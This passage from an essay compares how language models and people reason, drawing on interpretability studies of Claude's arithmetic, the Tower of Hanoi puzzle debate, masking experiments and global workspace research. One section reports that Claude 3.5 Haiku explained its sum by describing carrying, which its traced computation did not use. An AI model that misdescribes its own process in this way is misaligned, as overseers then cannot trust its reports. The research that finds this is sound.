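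The component for adding 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table. Many people also know the sums of single digits by heart. But someone using the school method would write 5, carry 1 to the tens column and add 3, 5 and 1. The researchers found nothing in the model that corresponded to carrying.

There are only 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99, so a large model could have stored every sum. Its correct answers therefore do not show whether it adds or looks up the whole sum, as Block's imaginary machine looks up its replies. The evidence that it adds comes from studying its internal computations.

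### Tracing the sum inside the model

A language model has layers of units called neurons, which process each piece of text, and attention layers, which move information between the pieces. One neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one explains little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model to approximate the neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a pair of last digits appears as a regular grid.

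They then drew a graph of how the active features affected one another and the answer, leaving out the weaker connections. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they changed the activity of features inside the original model and recorded its output.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in texts that contained no plus sign. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the model correctly predicted that year. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Its last digit went from 5 to 8, as it should if the model was adding. The simple prover passed a similar test when a change in its premises produced the matching change in its conclusion.

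The researchers also studied a short chain of inference. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model wrote "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The intermediate step about Texas therefore affected the answer, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

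Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model is imperfect and does not explain the attention layers, and the researchers used their own judgement to group and label features. Their experiments are good evidence that these mechanisms exist in one model and affect its answers, but not that every model adds in this way.

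Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and much more capable models have replaced it. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied three models from 2025 and found some evidence that the models use inconsistent algorithms for tasks such as arithmetic. They measured answers but did not trace features, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts the two-path account. Within its limits, the Haiku study shows a system whose steps are partly form-driven. The last digit of its answer depends on the last digits of the numbers, wherever those numbers appear, although the model also relies on memorised sums.

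### The explanation that came afterwards

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry, and it learned to produce similar ones.

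The explanation misdescribes what happened, but it is a valid justification, because adding with a carry does prove that 36 and 59 make 95. Minsky thought that people often supply the logic after reaching a conclusion by other means, and the model's output fits that pattern.

The explanation is poor evidence that the model consciously grasps why the answer is right, since the model could produce it just by learning from human explanations. But the explanation's inaccuracy does not show that the model lacks such a grasp. A person may see that a conclusion follows and still be wrong about how she reached it. Anthropic similarly notes, in a plain-language summary of the research, that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work.

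In this exchange the model gave its explanation after its answer. If a model writes out its steps first instead, each step becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. Such a model could in principle carry digits on the page as a pupil does. Whether models can follow a long procedure this way is a separate experimental question.

### Giving a model the algorithm

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. They used puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules.

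One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple way to move eight disks is to move the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the seven on top of it. The same method moves the seven, and so on down to a single disk. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

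Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but its accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Other reasoning models showed the same pattern. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size and checked every move with a simulator, so a single illegal move made a solution wrong. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although most were well below their limit on length.

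The researchers then included the algorithm in the prompt, and performance hardly changed. They found this striking, because carrying out a known method should be easier than discovering one. Achilles was similarly disappointed when he wrote another premise in his notebook. Adding the algorithm only adds text, which the model still has to turn into moves. Unlike the Tortoise, though, these models often made dozens of correct moves before going wrong, so they could take the next step, but not reliably enough to finish.

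Shojaee and colleagues repeated the trial with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces must change places along a line, and again supplying the algorithm did not help. This result is weaker than it looks, because the model still had to search for the solution. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, which determines every move, this one has the player try each possible move and back out of dead ends, which may take many more steps than the finished solution contains.

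The errors were also erratic. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves, but with twelve it went wrong before the fiftieth. In a puzzle about taking people across a river, it typically failed at about the fourth move, though the solution needed only eleven. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen few examples of that puzzle in training. If so, its success depended partly on familiarity and not just on the form of the problem.

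Chance does not explain the collapse. Language models usually choose each piece of text at random, with more probable pieces chosen more often. When the researchers turned this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at eight disks, whereas it had solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles with randomness on. A machine can therefore calculate without any randomness and still make illegal moves in a game whose rules it has followed many times.

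### Disputes about the puzzles

Lawsen (2025) objected to the experiments in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that some of the river puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs of people, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short because a full list of moves would be so long. One model had written that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long.

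Lawsen then asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high, although Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Writing the program shows more command of the general method than listing the moves would. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have reproduced a program it had seen many times.

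In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river puzzles and the largest towers. They replied that length could not be the main problem, because with eight disks the models usually made their first mistake about 40 or 50 moves into a 255-move solution. Lawsen's own estimate supports them, since at ten tokens, or pieces of text, per move, the allowance of 64,000 tokens should have been enough for at least twelve disks.

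The Apple researchers also rejected letting models use programs, citing the Chinese Room to show that someone can use tools effectively without understanding the problem. But Searle's example works at least as well against their own test. The man in the room carries out a long procedure by hand without understanding it, and someone could move disks according to written instructions in the same way. Neither success nor failure in the test would therefore show whether a model understood the puzzle. The test measures whether a model can carry out a long sequence of form-driven steps and get a valid result.

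Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep the answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position already reached. The model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they did worse and often moved back and forth without progress. But when the researchers used only river puzzles that had solutions, the model reliably solved some with 100 pairs and about 200 crossings. The hardest cases were small ones, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Both sides in the dispute were therefore partly right, because some of the reported failures came from unsolvable puzzles but the trouble with the Tower of Hanoi was real.

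### Small errors over many steps

A model can fail at a long procedure even if every step is easy. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it completes *t* steps correctly with probability *pᵗ*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to work out how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half. The limit is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9 per cent, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step allows a task about ten times as long.

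To test whether models could carry out a plan without having to make one, researchers gave them a list of words with a number for each, then named words one after another and asked for a running total. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning did badly. In one group of open models, nearly all were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step also declined as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Reasoning models did not show this effect and completed many more steps. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432.

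Sinha and colleagues conclude that people have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. Raju and Netrapalli reach a similar view from a different direction. They suppose that a model's attention to the relevant part of the text is always slightly off, that these small errors add up over a long text, and that the model gives a wrong answer once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task and two other numbers, a rate of noise and the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. With two such directions, it reduces to

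accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* the rate of noise. Suppose that *r* is 0.0001. Accuracy is then about 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. On a graph this would look like a collapse, although the model works in the same way throughout. The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, but it was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one.

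The distinction between reasoning and execution is useful, but it does not excuse every failure. Someone who knows how to prove a theorem but makes a mistake in line 40 has not proved it. If knowing a rule of inference is an ability to apply it, as Ryle thought, then a thinker who applies it unreliably knows it less well. The failures show that these models' reasoning was unreliable over many steps, but not that it was an illusion.

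The models in the Apple study are now out of date, and later work has mostly used other tasks or given the model extra support. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution to the Tower of Hanoi with more than a million moves, using a method that keeps the models' errors from building up. The whole arrangement solved the puzzle, just as the men with the slips of paper reached the conclusion about the tank together and not individually. *LEAD* (2026) still reports that accuracy falls quickly on long sequences of simple steps, even when the model has the plan.

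In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had an openly available model from OpenAI compute MD5, a procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length code. Ordinary programs did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls to them in the right order and carry four large numbers from each call to the next. The researchers ran the model through two online services. On the first, it produced the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer, and another 71 runs produced no answer. On the second, two runs reached an answer, both wrong, and another 71 produced none. The researchers had abandoned some of the unanswered runs during development, but 21 out of 34 still overstates the model's reliability.

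The model's success collapsed when the researchers removed its earlier reasoning from its input, and did not recover when they put the same words elsewhere in the input. Turing's human computer could stop and come back later because she had left herself a note with instructions for continuing. The model also depended on its notes, and they had to be where it had learned to use them.

### Exact parts and logical wholes

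The hardware was exact in all these cases, but the results varied. The simple prover follows exact rules in both its gates and its logic. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses exact hardware arithmetic to compute rough estimates, and it gets the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 made an illegal move even though its arithmetic was exact and random sampling was turned off. We therefore can't tell whether a system will reason well just from knowing that every transistor works correctly.

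Exact hardware does not show that the system cannot reason, either. Haiku estimates although its transistors do not, just as a calculator adds although none of its transistors can. If exact parts ruled out logical thinking, they would also rule it out in brains because, as Hofstadter saw, a neuron follows physical laws as strictly in a good argument as in a fallacy.

This removes an objection to the hosting view but does not prove the view. The weather also behaves untidily while following exact laws, so such behaviour is not a sign of thought. An opponent can also say that "the sum is near 92" is only the researchers' label for a pattern of numbers. But changing that pattern has an effect whatever it is called, which is enough to show that some of the model's steps depend on form, though not that 92 means anything to the model. A supporter of the hosting view can say that a system of exact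 parts might also understand its premises and be aware that a conclusion follows, but she would need other evidence to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku, or any later model, is such a system.

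## People reasoning with and without awareness

The non-mechanical argument depends on two claims, that all logical thinking is conscious and that no conscious thought is mechanical. Psychologists can test both claims in people. If people draw valid conclusions from premises they are unaware of, some logical thinking may not be conscious. If people need awareness to follow a series of fixed steps, some conscious thought is mechanical in the sense that matters for comparing people with computers.

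### A premise nobody noticed

People can easily read a digit that appears on a screen for a twentieth of a second. But if strings of random characters appear in the same place just before and after it, most people notice only the strings. Psychologists call this masking. To check that a masked digit went unseen, researchers can ask people afterwards whether they noticed it. But people may not mention a faint impression, so a stricter test is to tell them about the digit and have them guess it over many trials. Those who do no better than chance probably had no conscious access to it.

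In *Deduction without awareness*, Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012) used masking to hide a premise. Students read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" for two and a half seconds and had to remember it. A masked digit then appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a visible digit, and the students pressed a key to show whether the visible digit was odd or even. Nobody asked them to infer anything. When the masked digit was 3 and the visible one was 8, the visible digit was the conclusion of a modus ponens inference. The researchers compared these trials with others that looked the same to the students but had an unrelated masked digit, such as 5.

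Of the 54 students, 41 remembered the sentences well enough for the researchers to include them. None reported noticing a masked digit. Yet they judged the 8 about 21 milliseconds faster when the masked digit was 3. The other sentences had no such effect:

| Sentence | Masked digit | Visible digit | Does the visible digit follow? | Speed against comparison trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 3 then 8 | 3 | 8 | yes (modus ponens) | 21 ms faster |
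| Not 3, or 8 | 3 | 8 | yes | 10 ms slower |
| If not 3 then not 8 | 8 | 3 | yes | 6 ms slower |
| If 3 then 8 | 8 | 3 | no | 10 ms faster |
| 3 or 8 | 3 | 8 | no | 16 ms slower |

Only the difference for modus ponens was statistically reliable. The figure for "Not 3, or 8" also includes trials that reversed the two halves of the sentence.

A simple association between 3 and 8 would not explain this, because "3 or 8" presents the same digits in the same order. Nor does validity, since the visible digit also follows validly from two of the sentences that had no effect. A later experiment with "Every 3 is together with an 8" again found no effect. The masked digit seems to have triggered something specific to "if".

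The evidence that the digit was wholly unseen is suggestive but not strong. When the researchers told 43 new students about the masked digit and made them guess it, the average score was 21 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for blind guessing. The eighteen students who did no better than chance were still 14 milliseconds faster on modus ponens in the main task. But selecting people for their low scores creates a problem known as regression to the mean, which the psychologist David Shanks raised about such studies in 2017. A student who can identify the digit 18 per cent of the time may score 14 per cent by bad luck and be counted as having seen nothing. In this small group, the advantage of modus ponens over the other sentences also just missed statistical significance.

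Even at face value, the experiment masked only the 3. The students consciously read the "if" sentence, and the thirteen who remembered such sentences poorly showed no effect. Only one step, from the masked 3 to a readiness for 8, happened without awareness. That step seems to have depended on the form of the sentence. If steps that depend on form are enough for logical thinking, then some logical thinking happens in people who are not aware that anything follows. Someone who accepts Boghossian's taking condition will answer that being ready to see an 8 is different from concluding that there is one.

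### Unseen sums and unseen instructions

Other psychologists have made much bolder claims. Ran Hassin proposed that unconscious processes can carry out every fundamental high-level function that conscious processes can. *Definitely maybe* describes his two reasons for thinking this plausible in advance: conscious processing has a very limited capacity, and consciousness as we know it may have evolved recently. These are reasons to expect the unconscious to do a lot, but they don't support the claim that it can perform every such function.

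Sklar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people could solve subtraction problems with several terms without being aware of seeing them. They showed the problem to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, a technique called continuous flash suppression. The patterns can hide the problem for a second or more, which gives any unconscious process far more time than ordinary masking does. People then responded faster to a visible number if it was the answer.

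*Unconscious arithmetic processing* describes a direct replication in which 94 participants were shown the hidden sum for 1.3 seconds. It found evidence for unconscious addition but not for subtraction. The original claim was about subtraction, so this is at most a partial success. An effect that moves from one operation to another looks more like chance than a stable ability.

Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, report that several critics have also challenged the original study, including Shanks and the psychologists Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann, who reanalysed its data. Tal and Mudrik tested a different finding, by François Ric and Dominique Muller, which bears even more directly on following instructions. In 2012 Ric and Muller masked both an instruction and a pair of digits. People responded faster to a visible 5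 after the masked word for "add" and the masked digits 2 and 3, but not after the masked word for "represent". If the result was sound, people had read an unseen instruction, kept it in mind for over a second and carried it out on unseen digits.

Tal and Mudrik thought the original check on awareness was too weak. Ric and Muller had asked people to name the pair of digits out of 25 possibilities, so someone who had seen one digit clearly would still usually fail. They had also not checked whether people saw the instruction. Tal and Mudrik published their plan before collecting data, tripled the number of trials, adjusted the display to each person's eyesight and asked after every trial what the person had seen. They tested 269 people and could use the data from 126. Among the others, 74 could identify the masked material better than chance and 87 had too few usable trials. The effect did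 not appear, even when they put back everyone they had excluded for reasons other than awareness. A second experiment that copied the original more closely did not find it either.

Failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, but this search was large and careful. At present there is little reason to believe that people can follow this kind of instruction without being aware of it.

### One operation or two

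The difference between a single step and a series of steps may explain much of this pattern. In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) gave people a digit and asked them to add or subtract 2, then compare the result with 5. If the digit is 4 and the task is to add, the result is 6 and the correct answer is "larger". A person who compared the 4 itself with 5 would answer "smaller".

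Sackur and Dehaene found that people start comparing the digit on the screen before the result of the addition reaches the comparison, so the two operations partly overlap, although the task requires doing one after the other. When the digit was masked, people could still do each operation by itself, but they could not use the result of one in the other. The researchers concluded that chaining operations in this way is slow, effortful, imperfect and dependent on conscious control.

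In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) report two experiments in which people did two quick, visible tasks. The second task either was independent of the first or needed its result. Linking the tasks added time beyond the usual delay from doing two things in succession, and made response times more variable.

Modus ponens with one masked premise is a single operation, so Reverberi's result is compatible with Sackur and Dehaene's. A harder test would be to show people "If 3 then 8" and "If 8 then 5", then a masked 3, and see whether they respond faster to a visible 5. If chaining the two inferences requires awareness, the masked 3 should not speed up their response.

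### The human Turing machine

Global workspace theory offers a reason why chaining should need awareness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version. According to the summary in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), the brain has many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or keeping one's balance, which work at the same time and largely in isolation. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and apply it to a new problem. On this theory, becoming conscious of information is the same as it entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less".

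The main evidence for the theory is a pattern of brain activity that researchers call ignition. When a person notices a faint stimulus, activity suddenly grows after about 250 milliseconds and spreads to distant parts of the brain. An unnoticed stimulus causes only a small wave of activity that soon dies away. The theory also explains why people attending to one thing can fail to notice another, even a person in a gorilla costume.

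If adding and comparing are separate processes, the 6 has to get from one to the other. The workspace can carry it there, but a masked digit never enters the workspace. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, by Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, models this kind of routing with simulated neurons.

In 2011 Ariel Zylberberg, Dehaene and two colleagues described the brain as a "human Turing machine". In their account, many unconscious processes work in parallel during each step, and groups of neurons that favour different next actions compete until one group wins. The winning action has the form of a rule like "in this situation, do that". It changes what the person holds in memory, and the next competition starts from there. The woman doing long division has to divide 46 by 23, so "write 2" wins, and her next step is to subtract. Turing's human computer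 moved from one state of mind to the next in much the same way.

If this is right, the non-mechanical argument gets the relation between consciousness and rules nearly backwards. The unconscious processes are the fast, parallel ones that nobody could write down as a list of instructions. People need conscious access for the thinking that most resembles running a program, such as when Dreyfus's novice driver thinks about the rule for changing gear.

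A defender can retreat to the revised premise that consciously *grasping that a conclusion follows* never consists in fixed steps. Passing a 6 from addition to comparison doesn't involve this kind of grasp, and the experiments did not try to measure it. She can also object that the human Turing machine is still a theory. The masking experiments support the claim that chaining steps needs conscious access more directly than they support any particular account of how the brain chains them.

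### Conscious mistakes and quick logic

Awareness of the premises does not make people logical. The English psychologist Peter Wason showed this in the 1960s with a selection task. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

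Most people choose the A, often together with the 4. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Typically only about one person in ten gets this right, even though the cards are not masked and there is no time limit.

People do much better when the rule is familiar, such as "if a person is drinking beer, she must be over 18". The cards now stand for four drinkers and show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", and around three-quarters of people correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Both problems have an "if … then" rule, and in both the right cards are the one that fits the first part and the one that fails the second, so people can't be relying only on logical form. Knowing about under-age drinking helps them find the right cards, though it may also change the task slightly, from finding out whether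 a rule is true to catching people who break it.

Beliefs affect simpler inferences too. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* reports that many people deny that a conclusion follows from premises that plainly entail it, because of what they already believe. Strict instructions to assume the premises help, but in one study of university students, only those of higher cognitive ability set their beliefs aside when given such instructions. When the instructions were more relaxed, these students were as "biased" as the others. Rejecting the conclusion can be reasonable, since people may be doubting a premise, as Harman's woman rightly does when she sees an empty drive.

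The psychologist Wim De Neys has argued that people also have fast logical intuitions. Take the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow, because things other than flowers could also need water. Many people accept the argument, but they tend to be slower and less confident than when logic and belief agree, as if they had partly noticed a problem. In other experiments, De Neys and his colleagues made people answer almost at once, while also remembering a pattern of dots, and then let them reconsider. People who ended with the right answer had often given it the first time, when they had little chance to deliberate.

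These people were aware of the premises, so De Neys's evidence concerns reasoning without deliberation, not reasoning without awareness. It still weakens the idea that logic belongs only to slow, effortful thought, because a person may be sensitive to whether an argument is valid without working through steps they could report. Deliberation also doesn't guarantee correct logic, since Wason's participants could report their steps and often reached the wrong answer.

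### A workspace in a language model

Global workspace theory defines conscious access by how a system uses information, so researchers can look for it in machines. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They began with the fact that people can usually put a conscious thought into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either now or later. To find these patterns, they measured how a small change at one layer alters the activity at the last layer, and averaged the result over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts. In symbols, the average is

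J = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*],

where *h* is the list of numbers at the chosen layer and *h*_final is the list at the end. A pattern that leads to a word in only one special context has little effect on the average. A pattern that disposes the model to use the word in many contexts has a large one. The researchers call the collection of such patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for this kind of derivative.

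Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several experiments showing that the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, affects more than the words the model is about to write. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. The pattern for "spider" becomes active before the model answers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several computations were using the same representation.

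Other processing bypassed the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

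This resembles Sackur and Dehaene's finding that people can do single operations on a masked digit but cannot chain them. The suppression experiment alone would be weak evidence, because any damage is likely to impair the hardest tasks first. The replacements are better evidence, because general damage would not change the answer from eight legs to exactly six.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that these patterns have several functions of conscious access: the model can report them, bring them up on request and reason with them. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. They also don't claim that it has the whole brain architecture described in the theory. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate through the same circuits, whereas the model's develops in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Anthropic adds that the model's workspace consists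 almost entirely of words, while people also think in images, sounds and planned movements. The method can find only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark. They say Claude has many of the ingredients that, on a functional view, point to some degree of consciousness in a machine. But they advise caution, because Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and probably no sense of being the same self over time. They also think ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry into the workspace, still needs to be fully demonstrated. Later analyses by Gurnee's team did find something like it when the model received ambiguous evidence.

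Anthropic studied its own model and invited this commentary from two founders of the theory, who had also suggested some of the experiments. Anthropic says a separate commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes an independent replication of some of the findings on another model. The replication makes the basic result more credible, but it is not evidence either way on whether having a workspace amounts to being conscious.

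### Access, experience and other kinds of reasoner

All these studies measure conscious access. When a student says that she saw no digit, or cannot guess it, the digit was not available for her to report or use. This does not prove that she had no experience of the 3 when it appeared. Some philosophers think that people can briefly experience more than they can report. If they are right, Reverberi's students may have briefly experienced the 3, in which case their modus ponens was not free of phenomenal consciousness. In the study of Claude, by contrast, the researchers found information that was available for report, but nobody knows whether any experience goes with it.

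Dehaene and Naccache expect this difficulty to disappear once scientists understand conscious information processing in enough detail. They suspect that people who insist consciousness requires something further are relying on a hidden form of dualism. But they also recognise that a critic could cite Claude as a counterexample. If Claude has a global workspace but no experience, then consciousness must involve more than a workspace. This objection depends on Claude lacking experience, and neither side has a test for that.

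A need that people have doesn't necessarily apply to every reasoner. A processor can multiply two twenty-digit numbers without the paper most people would need. Similarly, the brain may need conscious access to chain steps of reasoning because its specialised processes have few other ways to exchange results. The simple prover passes results from one step to the next through its list. It can chain thousands of steps this way, and hardly anyone thinks it is aware of the intermediate results.
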